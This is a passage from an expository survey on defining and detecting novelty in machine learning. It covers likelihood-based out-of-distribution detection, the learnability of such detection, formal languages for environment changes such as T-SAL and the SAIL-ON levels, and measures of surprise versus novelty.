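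Glow assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The paper reports densities in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. The photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 dimensions. Likewise, a model trained on the clothing pictures in FashionMNIST averaged 2.958 on new clothing pictures and 1.833 on handwritten digits from MNIST. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

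The paper's explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. Their pixel values have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10's but vary less, so they lie closer to the middle of the distribution. An approximate calculation for a simplified version of Glow predicts higher densities for house numbers whatever the model's parameter values. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that fading photographs towards grey raised the photographs' densities, and that images of a single colour had the highest densities.

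The models almost never generated pictures of house numbers, which suggested that these images lay outside the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a test on batches of images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and 100% of batches of ten, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

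The test failed on some other collections. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs with more classes, even with 150 images per batch. For a Glow model trained on faces, the densities of faces and CIFAR-10 images overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could separate them. Results also depended on the type of model. After training on clothing, one type flagged 99% of two-image batches from NotMNIST, another foreign collection, while a second flagged only 1% of 25-image batches.

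Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found the same preference for simpler images in diffusion models, a newer type of generative model. They explain it by the fact that a region's probability is its density multiplied by its volume. Simple images vary in fewer ways, so they lie close to a lower-dimensional surface. The region around that surface has so little volume that a model can give it a very high density while assigning it only a tiny probability. In their illustration, the model draws from the foreign region with a small probability $\delta$, and both regions have width $\sigma$ in their main directions and a tiny thickness $\varepsilon$ in the others. The foreign region has one main direction and the familiar region has two, so the foreign density is higher whenever $\varepsilon < \sigma\delta$. With $\sigma =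 1$, $\delta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, it is about ten times as high.

Their detector therefore accepts an input only if the model gives it a high density and the model's distribution around it extends in many directions. The explanation also accounts for the one-way effect, because a model cannot give a high density to a more complex collection without also giving it enough probability that the model would generate such images. Kamkari and colleagues report that the detector matches or outperforms the best detectors built on the same models.

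Researchers still disagree about the cause. Le Lan and Dinh argue that such failures can occur even with a perfect model. Other work they cite attributes the failures to model errors, assuming that the distributions of familiar and foreign images don't overlap. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this assumption because the slightest Gaussian noise would make them overlap. *Resultant* (2024) reviews several explanations and calls the fundamental reasons unresolved. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) still proposes a fix.

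### When is detection learnable?

A learner trained only on known classes has no examples of the unknown inputs it must detect. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extension of their 2022 conference paper, shows when the learner can still succeed. In their setting, some share of the test inputs comes from unknown classes, and the learner knows neither that share nor the distribution of those inputs. It has to label inputs from known classes correctly and answer "unknown" for the rest.

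Detection is learnable over a range of situations if one algorithm comes ever closer to the best result its hypothesis set allows as the number $n$ of training examples grows. In symbols, for every situation $D$ in the range,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \quad \text{with } \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

Here $A(S)$ is the hypothesis the algorithm chooses given the training sample $S$, $R_D(h)$ is the average loss of hypothesis $h$ in situation $D$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the hypothesis set.

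If the range includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any hypothesis set that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting, because known and novel inputs can overlap. Suppose some celeriacs and some potatoes produce identical photographs. If celeriacs make up 1% of the items with those photographs, the scale does best to accept them all as potatoes, but if celeriacs make up 90%, it does best to reject them all. The training data contain only potatoes either way, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases.

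Detection can be unlearnable even when known and unknown inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that this happens when the hypothesis set has a finite VC dimension, its hypotheses can accept unlimited numbers of different inputs, and at least one hypothesis rejects each input. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of points that the hypotheses can divide in two in every possible way, which is three for straight lines in a plane. Under these conditions, known and unknown inputs may alternate in a pattern that no available hypothesis can separate, and the best compromise again depends on the share of unknown inputs.

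One of their positive results is that, for detectors built from standard fully connected networks and with no overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures technically meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Learnability is defined in the limit of unlimited data, so we can infer little from it about what a detector can achieve with a few million pictures.

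Another result applies when the known classes can have only finitely many distributions, for example because a designer works with a handful of datasets. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each of these distributions, a single hypothesis performs close to the best possible both on the known inputs and on every unknown distribution that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues consider detection learnable for images when the unknown images differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

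Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such negative results too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, in which a single guarantee must cover all cases, from the weaker non-uniform learnability. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker requirement.

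### When only the labels change

Suppose the shop starts selling its smaller potatoes as "salad potatoes", at a different price. Customers still put the same items on the same scale under the same lamp, so the photographs have the same distribution as before. But the scale now gives the wrong label for every small potato.

A detector that receives only photographs cannot notice this change, however many photographs it examines. Fang and colleagues use a standard measure of detection, the AUC, that makes the reason easy to see. Let $r$ be any function that scores inputs, with higher scores for more familiar ones. If $X$ is an input from before the change and $X'$ one from after it,

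$$\mathrm{AUC}(r) = P\big(r(X) > r(X')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(r(X) = r(X')\big)$$

A perfect detector has an AUC of 1. If $X$ and $X'$ have the same distribution, each is equally likely to get the higher score, so the AUC is ½ for every $r$. The shop could then find the problem only from other information, such as new labels or complaints at the till.

### Shift relative to a set of predictors

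The definitions so far compare distributions without considering how the system uses its inputs. An alternative definition counts a shift only if it could make the system's predictions wrong. Suppose a baker wants to predict which oven temperatures produce good bread, and assumes the good temperatures form a single interval. Loaves baked at 200, 210 and 220 degrees were good, while loaves baked at 180 and 250 were bad.

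At 190 degrees, some intervals that fit the data predict a good loaf and others a bad one, so the baker should make no prediction. At 300 degrees, every interval that fits predicts a bad loaf. A density threshold would flag 300 degrees because no training loaf was baked near that temperature, but the baker can safely predict a bad loaf. What counts as novel depends on the baker's hypothesis set. If it also allowed two separate intervals of good temperatures, 300 degrees would become uncertain too.

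*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser et al., 2020) gives a prediction algorithm that can abstain. It receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, which an adversary who knows the whole system may have chosen. For any hypothesis set with a finite VC dimension, it guarantees a low error rate on the test inputs and a low abstention rate on inputs from the training distribution. No such guarantee existed before, even for intervals on a line.

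A finite VC dimension is enough for the algorithm in *Beyond Perturbations*, but not for the learner that Fang and colleagues study, which has to identify inputs from unknown classes without access to any test inputs. The algorithm in *Beyond Perturbations* is given the test inputs and only has to avoid wrong answers, so it can accept a strange input whose label is clear. If all the test inputs are strange enough, it may have to abstain on nearly all of them.

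*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) applies a similar idea to whole distributions. The learner has labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled ones from the test distribution, and it tries to certify that its classifier will make few errors on test inputs. If it succeeds, the difference between the distributions does no harm. The paper gives efficient methods for several hypothesis sets, including linear classifiers and decision trees. But it assumes that the training inputs follow either a Gaussian distribution or a uniform one over strings of plus and minus ones, and photographs of fruit follow neither.

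These methods suit an engineer who cares about one system's mistakes, but they suit an examiner less well because the same input can count as a problem for one system and not for another with a different hypothesis set. They also miss the salad potatoes, because unlabelled photographs contain no information about the new label.

In practice, most detectors do not use such guarantees. Many instead rely on the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier, or on the distance between an input's features and those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither quantity measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. The scale can be uncertain about an oddly shaped potato that comes from the training distribution, while the linear classifier classified a coconut as a potato with high confidence.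 Li and colleagues conclude that such errors are irreducible, and that larger models, more data, combined methods and training on outliers all fail to remove the mismatch. They also argue that generative models have fundamental limitations of their own.

A shopkeeper has good reason to check an uncertain label whichever distribution the item came from. Uncertainty is therefore useful as a warning of likely mistakes, which fits the predictor-relative view. But that doesn't make it a test for novelty, and it can fail even as a warning, as the confident mistake about the coconut shows.

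## When have the rules of the environment changed?

When the shop renamed its smaller potatoes, the photographs stayed the same and only the correct labels changed. A new rule in a game or a house can also leave each individual observation looking ordinary. Some researchers therefore define this kind of novelty by comparing descriptions of the environment from before and after the change. An environment transformation is an operation that turns the old description into the new one.

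### Langley's four elements

Langley (2019) presents an early version of this idea in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, which appeared at a conference in 2020. His main example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that was built for coastal waters near the surface but enters an unfamiliar region. He describes an environment by four elements, any of which can change.

| Element | What it contains | A change for the vehicle |
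|---|---|---|
| Space-time setting | The extent of space, and fields such as salinity that have a value at each place and time | The water's viscosity, once constant, varies from place to place |
| Structures | Objects and their categories, and the contents of agents' memories | An unfamiliar kelp fouls the propellers |
| Processes | Physical processes, the effects of actions, and perception | Chemical reactions near a volcanic vent degrade the batteries |
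| Constraints | Natural laws, and agents' goals, values and social norms | Collecting samples becomes more or less important |

Langley keeps this description separate from the agent's own model of the environment, which may use a different notation. He proposes no specific formalism but says a full theory would need one for stating transformations. Researchers could then use it to describe paths through a space of possible worlds.

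The four elements depend on each other, which makes it hard to say whether the rules have changed. A change in the water's viscosity, for example, alters how the vehicle moves even if the laws of motion stay the same. Whether a rule has changed depends on which quantities the modeller includes in the state. In the equation $w_{t+1} = T(w_t, a_t)$, if friction is part of the world state $w$, waxing the floor changes $w$ and leaves the transition function $T$ the same. If the modeller leaves friction out of $w$, the same wax changes $T$.

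### The SAIL-ON hierarchy

DARPA's first list of novelties for SAIL-ON had nine varieties: object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. Langley, who reports the list from a 2019 presentation by Ted Senator, matched each variety to part of his own scheme. For example, he matched capabilities to the effects of an agent's actions, and relations to physical constraints. He matched none to the processes of perception, so a fault in the vacuum cleaner's camera has no obvious place on the list.

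A working group from the programme later replaced the nine varieties with eight levels. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues) lists them as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Agents differ from objects in having a will, and "actions" means the behaviour of agents other than the one under test. Each level covers new classes, new attributes and new representations, which were separate varieties in the earlier list.

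Levels 1 to 3 concern single entities, levels 4 and 5 concern several entities together, and levels 6 to 8 concern "complex phenomena". The levels do not rank novelties by difficulty, because the programme's teams also classed novelties within the levels as easy, medium or hard.

The definitions were informal and changed over time. Doctor and colleagues define level 6, "rules", as global constraints that affect all entities. A January 2022 version calls this level "environments" and defines it as a change that may affect the whole task space and does not depend on a specific entity. A rise in temperature fits the later definition but is hardly a new constraint. The 2022 version also says that people will disagree about what counts as goal-oriented behaviour, and that this is fine.

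In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) report that groups creating novelties for these levels applied different standards. They also say that the word "hierarchy" survives for historical reasons and that the levels need not form one. They replace the informal definitions with tests that a computer could carry out.

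### A language for describing changes

The tests use the Transformation and Simulator Abstraction Language (T-SAL), which borrows heavily from PDDL, a family of languages for describing planning problems. A T-SAL environment consists of a domain and a scenario generator.

The domain describes how the environment works. It lists the types of things that exist and the functions that describe them, such as the velocity of a cart. It also describes three sources of change: actions, events and processes. Actions are chosen by an agent, such as pushing a cart. Events happen at an instant without anyone choosing them, such as a cart meeting the conditions for winning. Processes, such as the gradual tilting of a pole, continue for as long as their conditions hold.

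The scenario generator creates agents' starting situations by drawing objects and initial values at random. It also contains a calculation that scores each agent's performance. In the paper's CartPole example, the score is minus the sum of the squared angles of the agent's poles, so it is zero when every pole is upright and lower when any pole leans.

An R-transformation changes the domain. Molineaux and colleagues list 30 R-transformations. Ten add or remove types, functions and other parts of the state description, six change actions, eight change events and six change processes. A T-transformation changes the scenario generator. Five of the six kinds set or replace starting values, objects or the distributions that produce them, and the sixth replaces the performance calculation. The letters come from Wiggins's formal theory of creativity, in which R stands for the rules that define a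 space and T for the rules for exploring it.

If $t$ is a transformation, $d$ a domain and $sg$ a scenario generator, then

$$\text{apply}(t, d, sg) = (d', sg')$$

gives the new environment. Longer changes are sequences of transformations, applied one after another.

The paper's Mudworld example shows what a T-transformation can do. Six rovers travel across a grid of 36 squares, and each square has a 30% chance of being muddy. If an experimenter raised that chance to 60%, the distribution of scenarios would shift but the rules would not change, because mud would still affect a rover in the same way.

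Whether a change is a T-transformation or an R-transformation depends on how someone writes the description of the environment. If gravity in CartPole is a quantity with a starting value, the experimenter can double it with a T-transformation. If gravity is a number inside the formula for the pole's motion, doubling it requires an R-transformation, even though the pole falls the same way in both cases.

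### A gravitational jump in CartPole

One of the paper's examples adds a "gravitational jump" that tilts every pole once every 20 units of time. The sequence has eight transformations.

1. `ADDFUNCTION(JUMP-TIME, [], [])` adds a quantity that will serve as a clock. The empty brackets mean that it belongs to no cart, block or agent.
2. `ADDPROCESS(JUMP-TICKS, [], [])` adds a process to drive the clock.
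3. `ADDPROCESSCHANGE(JUMP-TICKS, (INCREASE (JUMP-TIME) (* DT 1)))` makes the clock advance by one per unit of time. DT stands for a small step in time.
4. `ADDEVENT(JUMP-PULLS, [?C], [CART])` adds an event that can happen to any cart, written as `?C`.
5. `ADDTRIGGER(JUMP-PULLS, (> (JUMP-TIME) 20))` makes the event happen when the clock passes 20.
6. `ADDEVENTEFFECT(JUMP-PULLS, (INCREASE (POLE-ANGLE ?C) 5))` increases the angle of the cart's pole by 5.
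7. `ADDEVENTEFFECT(JUMP-PULLS, (SET (JUMP-TIME) 0))` resets the clock.
8. `ADDFLUENTGENERATOR(JUMP-TIME, ALLPERMUTATIONS([], UNIFORMRANDOM(0, 20)))` starts the clock at a random value between 0 and 20.

The last step is a T-transformation and the other seven are R-transformations. Because the start is random, an agent cannot rely on the first jump coming at a fixed moment. Between jumps the pole behaves exactly as before, so an agent may need to watch for up to 20 units of time to see any difference.

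### Tests for the eight levels

Each test takes a domain and a sequence of transformations and returns true or false. The table summarises what each test checks for, with the paper's CartPole examples.

| Level | What the sequence must do | CartPole example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Add a type or property of objects, or change the starting values of a property | Blocks start at twice their usual speed |
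| 2. Agents | Do the same for agents | Other agents push with a different force |
| 3. Actions | Change the conditions or effects of an action that the tested agent cannot perform | Each push uses up part of a limited budget |
| 4. Relations | Add or change a fixed relation between two or more entities | Carts must keep a minimum distance from blocks |
| 5. Interactions | Change how an action affects a relation between two or more entities | An agent can switch to a nearby cart |
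| 6. Environments | Change an environmental quantity, event or process | The gravitational jump |
| 7. Goals | Replace the performance calculation | Agents score by lasting without winning or losing |
| 8. Events | Change an event that is not purely environmental | A moving "gravitational anomaly" pulls on carts that are in motion |

Under the tests for objects and agents, a new property counts only if some action, event or process depends on it, or if it affects the performance score. A new wall colour would therefore fail the object test if neither the score nor anything in the house depends on colour. The working group also excluded new objects of an existing type from level 1, so adding a tenth block to an environment with nine is not an object novelty.

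For level 6, a quantity is environmental if it belongs to no object or agent and no action alters it. An event is environmental if its triggers refer to at least one environmental quantity and otherwise only to positions. The clock JUMP-TIME is an environmental quantity. JUMP-PULLS is an environmental event because its only trigger refers to that clock and nothing else. The jump therefore passes the test for level 6 and fails the other seven.

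If the jump affected only moving carts, JUMP-PULLS would need another trigger that refers to the cart's velocity. A push alters that velocity, so the event would no longer be purely environmental, and the sequence would pass the test for level 8. But it would still pass the test for level 6, because step 8 sets the starting values of an environmental quantity. The paper's example for level 8 passes both tests for the same reason, although the programme intended the levels to be mutually exclusive.

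Other tests fit the informal definitions loosely. The programme defines goal novelty mainly in terms of other agents' goals, whereas the formal test accepts any new way of calculating performance, including the tested agent's. The formal definition of level 3 requires an action that the tested agent cannot perform, but the limited budget in the example applies to every agent's pushes.

A larger problem is that a novelty's level can depend on how the modeller describes the environment. Suppose a modeller describes the vacuum cleaner's house in T-SAL and gives the whole floor a single number for grip, which affects how the robot moves. The wax gives this number new starting values, so it is a level 6 novelty. If grip is instead a property of each wheel, the wax is a level 1 novelty, and if grip is a property of the robot, the wax is a level 2 novelty.

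The modeller might also have no number for grip and represent the wax by changing the effects of the robot's driving action. The wax then passes none of the eight tests. Level 3 excludes actions that the tested agent can perform, and level 5 requires an effect on a relation between two or more entities, but driving changes only the robot's position.

Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say it has changed the level of some novelties in practice. They expect the problem to be worse for agents that learn their own descriptions, since an agent's description can differ from a human's and still fit the same observations. An earlier formalism by Molineaux and Dannenhauer compared the old and new environments directly, without specifying a series of edits between them. It left less room for alternative descriptions but could not express categories that people find intuitive,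 such as the eight levels.

T-SAL also cannot describe what an agent can observe. According to the paper, no sequence of T-SAL transformations can represent a robot gaining or losing a GPS signal. For the same reason, T-SAL cannot represent the phantom obstacle in the corridor.

### Which changes give an agent something to learn?

A generator that applies transformations at random will produce many changes that make no difference. In *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues built such a generator with 24 kinds of transformation. They estimate that a single transformation can turn Snake, an environment from a 2018 planning competition, into at least 48,573 new environments. For Data Network, from the same competition, the figure is 1,570,323.

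One framework defines a novelty as a triple $(\sigma, \sigma_M, \alpha)$ of an original environment, a modified environment and an agent. The triple includes the agent because its sensors and abilities affect what it can experience, but the definition does not depend on what the agent has learned. The two environments must differ either in their transitions or in what the agent observes, whereas T-SAL does not cover observation.

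The generator searches for novelties that meet three conditions, which depend on the agent's possible policies. A policy is a rule that selects an action based on everything the agent has done and observed so far.

A novelty is relevant if some policy $\pi$, from some starting state $s_0$, has a different expected performance in the two environments:

$$\exists \pi, s_0:\; \mathrm{EPP}(\pi, s_0, \sigma) \neq \mathrm{EPP}(\pi, s_0, \sigma_M)$$

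Here EPP is the expected performance of the policy. A novelty is noticeable if some policy almost always leads to a certain set of experiences in the modified environment but almost never does in the original. It is controllable if some policy performs better in the modified environment than the original environment's best policy does there. The formula for controllability requires only that the new policy do at least as well, which is always possible by keeping the old policy, so the stricter wording in the text is presumably the intended definition.

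The wax meets all three conditions if a robot could detect the slipping and clean more of the house by driving more gently. The new paint is noticeable and, surprisingly, also relevant under the formula, because a policy of cleaning only while the walls are white would perform worse after the repainting. No sensible robot would use that policy, but the formula requires only that such a policy exist. The paint fails the controllability condition if the robot's old policy ignores colour and remains the best one.

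In their experiments, Dannenhauer and colleagues use a narrower check for relevance. A planning program makes one plan from the old description and another from the new one, and a simulator runs both plans in the modified environment. The novelty counts as relevant if the two plans get different scores on at least one of ten problems. The result depends on one planner rather than on every possible policy.

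### Novelty as a failed plan

We can also define a rule change by what it does to an agent's plans. Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, consider an agent whose knowledge has four parts,

$$\Sigma = \langle \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{F}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{O} \rangle$$

The set $\mathcal{E}$ contains the entities the agent knows, such as trees. The predicates in $\mathcal{F}$ are statements that can be true or false of these entities, and $\mathcal{S}$ contains the states the agent can describe. Each operator in $\mathcal{O}$ is an action with its preconditions and expected effects. A plan is a list of operators that should lead from the current state to the goal.

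A novelty is then a tuple of additions,

$$\mathcal{N} = \langle \mathcal{E}', \mathcal{F}', \mathcal{S}', \mathcal{O}' \rangle$$

where the new entities, states and operators do not overlap with the known ones, and the agent does not know the new predicates. Like Muhammad and colleagues, Goel and colleagues also require that the agent could not have derived the novelty from what it already knows. Finally, the novelty must cause an impasse, in which the agent carries out an operator and its expected effects do not occur.

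One example is a grid world inspired by the game Minecraft, in which an agent has to make a pogo stick. It cuts logs from trees, turns them into planks and sticks, makes a tap, and uses the tap to extract rubber from a tree. The novelty is a rubber tree. The agent can now get rubber only by placing the tap in front of it, so its usual operator for extracting rubber fails. It learns by trial and error to stand one block away from the tree, place the tap and use the old operator. Once it has the rubber, it returns to its original plan.

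This definition suits an agent that has to decide when to stop and learn, because the agent can detect an impasse by itself. It also excludes the new paint, which does not interfere with any plan. But the tuple contains only additions, whereas 14 of the 30 R-transformations in T-SAL remove something. When rooks start to move like bishops, the diagonal moves can be new operators in $\mathcal{O}'$, but the tuple cannot record that the straight moves are gone.

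Requiring an impasse also excludes changes that make a task easier. If trees began to yield finished planks, the agent could save a step, but it would never discover this from a plan that still worked.

### Barriers and shortcuts

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) defines novelty to include helpful changes. The definition applies to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states $\mathcal{S}$, actions $\mathcal{A}$, transition probabilities $\mathcal{P}$ and a reward function $\mathcal{R}$. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

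Balloch defines a novelty as a transformation that turns a source process, on which the agent trained, into a target process, which the agent has never met. He divides each process into a domain and a task:

$$\mathcal{D} = \{\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}\}, \qquad \mathcal{T} = \{\mathcal{R}, \Pi^*\}$$

Here $\Pi^*$ is the set of optimal solutions. The new paint changes the domain if colour is part of the state, but it does not change the task, because the best way to clean stays the same. If a chess player must suddenly capture all the opponent's pawns, only the task changes. The wax changes both, because the robot's movements have different results and the best way to drive is different. Balloch's research deals only with changes to both.

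He then classifies novelties by how they affect the length of the best solutions. A barrier novelty makes them longer, as when a door that needed one key now needs two. A shortcut novelty makes them shorter, as when a locked door no longer needs a key or deadly lava becomes safe to walk on. A delta novelty changes the solutions but not their length, as when a blue key opens the door instead of a yellow one.

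A barrier becomes a shortcut if we exchange the source and the target. Locking a door creates a barrier for an agent that trained with the door open, and unlocking it creates a shortcut for an agent that trained with it locked. The agent notices the barrier because the locked door stops it, but it may miss the shortcut and keep fetching a key it no longer needs, because its old route still works. Langley's statement of the learning problem leaves out such shortcuts because it begins with changes that degrade performance.

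Balloch's classification requires knowing the best solutions before and after the change. These are easy to find in his small grid worlds, where a few dozen moves lead to the goal. Nobody knows the best way to play ordinary chess, let alone chess in which rooks move like bishops, so the classification is hard to apply to chess.

The classification into barriers, shortcuts and deltas assumes, for simplicity, that the number of actions, the size of the observations and the reward for reaching the goal stay the same. It does not consider changed goals, although the definition of a task allows for them.

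### Measuring novelty by the number of edits

If a novelty turns one description into another, we could measure it by how much editing this takes. Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, applies this idea to the agent's own knowledge, treating its abilities as a set of skill programs and adaptation as the revision of these programs. The representation edit distance is the amount of editing needed to turn the programs from before the novelty into those from after it. He proposes it as a measure of how difficult the adaptation is.

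He describes the measure as an intuitive approximation to a change in information content. Information theory defines such a quantity precisely as the conditional Kolmogorov complexity $K(B \mid A)$, which Hahn et al. (2003) explain in the context of similarity. It is the length of the shortest program that takes $A$ as input and produces $B$. It is small if a simple instruction turns $A$ into $B$, even if many symbols differ. But no general procedure can compute it, so in practice a researcher has to count edits in a particular representation.

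The number of edits can vary greatly with the representation. Suppose a chess program stores the four directions in which a rook can move. A programmer can make rooks move like bishops with four edits, replacing each direction with a diagonal. Another program might store a table of every move a rook can make on an empty board. A rook can reach 14 squares from any position, so the table has 64 × 14 = 896 entries. The programmer has to delete all of them and add the 560 moves that bishops can make, which takes 1,456 edits. The two programs have the same rules as each other both before and after the change.

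Kolmogorov complexity largely avoids this problem, because a short program can generate all the bishop moves for the table. The choice of programming language still affects the complexity, but by no more than a constant that is the same for all inputs. That constant can be larger than the difference in complexity between two small rule changes.

The choice of representation can even reverse which of two changes counts as more novel. *Measurement of Novelty Difficulty in Monopoly* applies Alspector's measure to the board game, using a graph (a set of points joined by links) as the agent's mental model. If the graph links each property to its colour, repainting Boardwalk alone changes one link and repainting Boardwalk and Park Place together changes two, so the double repainting counts as more novel. If the graph instead links properties in the same colour group, repainting Boardwalk alone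 removes one link, while repainting both leaves the graph unchanged. The distances from this second graph agree better with how much each repainting affects play.

Agents are also hard to compare with this measure, because the same rule change may require different numbers of edits to their programs. Neural networks are even harder to compare, since they usually store their skills in millions of shared parameters rather than in a separate program for each skill.

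## How does novelty differ from surprise and from a possibility never considered?

When an opponent's rook suddenly moves diagonally, a chess player cannot count the edits between the old rules and the new ones, because she does not know the new ones yet. She only knows that she expected something else. Many researchers therefore measure how surprising an event is to an observer. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. Some measure the mismatch between a prediction and an observation, and some correct for the observer's confidence. Others measure the probability that the environment has just changed, or how far the observer's beliefs have moved.

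### Improbability, changed beliefs and rarity

The Shannon surprise of an observation $x$, also called its surprisal, depends only on the observation's probability:

$$-\log_2 P(x)$$

An observation with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of ten bits.

Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start with an observer who gives each model $M$ of the world a probability $P(M)$. After the data $D$, Bayes' theorem turns this into a new probability $P(M \mid D)$. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones, which for a finite list of models is

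$$S(D) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\,\log_2 \frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M)}$$

Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow". One wow corresponds to a doubling of a model's probability.

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks there is an even chance that her scale's camera is faulty. A customer then weighs a dragon fruit, which one customer in 10,000 does whether or not the camera works. The event has a surprisal of 13.3 bits but a Bayesian surprise of zero, because it does not change her belief about the camera. Itti and Baldi use a case of this form to argue that detecting outliers can direct attention to useless data.

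Count-based novelty depends on how often the observer has met a state before. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, define it as

$$N(s) = -\log \frac{C(s) + 1}{t + n}$$

where $C(s)$ is the number of encounters with state $s$ in $t$ steps and $n$ is the number of possible states. The added 1 and $n$ have the same effect as one earlier encounter with every state. A state's novelty falls when the observer meets it and slowly rises while the observer meets other states instead.

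### Television noise

An old television without a signal shows "snow", a random pattern that changes with every frame. Suppose the screen has 10,000 pixels, each independently black or white with equal probability. Every possible frame has a probability of $2^{-10000}$. A viewer who knows these probabilities still gets a surprisal of 10,000 bits from each frame, and the thousandth frame is as surprising as the second.

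Bayesian surprise soon disappears. If the viewer turns on the television thinking there is a 10% chance of no signal, the first frame of snow makes her almost certain there is no signal. Her Bayesian surprise is $\log_2(1/0.1)$, or about 3.3 wows. The next frame barely changes her beliefs. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls this contrast the "snow-screen paradox".

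The count-based novelty of television snow depends on which frames count as the same state. If every pixel has to match, no frame will recur in the viewer's lifetime, so each is as new as the first. But if all snow counts as one state, its novelty falls with every frame. Someone has to choose what counts as the same state before counting, just as someone has to choose the labels before an input can belong to an unknown class.

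The measure of surprise that best predicts people's responses varies between experiments. Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people watching video clips. 72% of the viewers' gaze shifts went to places with more Bayesian surprise than average, and this measure predicted their gaze better than one based on outliers. But in *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, an approximation to Shannon surprise predicted how unpredictable listeners found a sequence much better than Bayesian surprise did. These results may be compatible, because what attracts a person's eye need not be what the person would rate as unpredictable.

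### Memory and expectation

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, argue that researchers often use the two words interchangeably even though they mean different things. On their account, something is novel if the observer's memory contains nothing close enough to it. It is surprising if it violates an expectation, so detecting surprise requires a prediction that can be compared with what happened.

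A familiar event can therefore be surprising. One of their examples is a driver who presses the unlock button on her key and finds the car door still locked. She has come across locked car doors many times, but she expected this one to be unlocked.

It is less clear whether something can be novel without being surprising. Barto and colleagues suggest that novelty may always bring surprise, at least for an observer who is constantly predicting what comes next. She cannot have predicted a thing she has never met, so its appearance violates her prediction. Xu and colleagues give a counterexample. If you know that somebody is collecting your fridge for repair, the kitchen without a fridge is new to you but does not surprise you. The warning works because you can imagine the new kitchen by combining familiar ideas, so nobody could warn you in the same way about something you had no way to describe.

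Barto and colleagues also reject the definition of novelty as low probability, which density thresholds rely on. An event that happened once, years ago, may be very unlikely to happen again, but if it does, it will still be familiar to an observer who remembers it vividly.

### An experiment with swapped pictures

Xu and colleagues tested whether novelty and surprise affect people differently. Each of their 12 participants saw a picture above four discs, and clicking a disc led to another picture. They had to find the shortest way to a goal picture. Seven of the other ten pictures formed a path to the goal, and the remaining three were traps that mostly led to each other. The first search took 118 clicks on average, whereas random clicking would have taken about 10,000. In the next four rounds, participants needed fewer than 20 clicks.

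The experimenters then swapped two pictures on the path without telling anyone. Participants knew both pictures well, but each now appeared where they expected the other. Xu and colleagues measured this surprise as a constant divided by the estimated probability of the next picture, given the current picture and the chosen disc.

They compared 13 algorithms by how well each accounted for the participants' clicks. During the first search, algorithms that sought out rarely seen pictures did better than algorithms that sought uncertain outcomes. After the swap, algorithms that learned faster from surprising events did best. In the algorithm that fitted best overall, the learning rate after a highly surprising event was more than eight times the rate after an expected one. Surprise and novelty also correlated with electrical activity in the brain at different times. The correlation with surprise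 came about 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The correlation with novelty began at about 200 milliseconds, and a second, negative one followed at about 450.

The experiment separates overall rarity from improbability in a particular context, which is not quite the distinction that Barto and colleagues draw. Participants had seen all the pictures before the experiment began, so no picture was absent from their memory. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be read as "rareness". It is a Shannon surprise calculated from how often a picture appears overall, regardless of the click that led to it.

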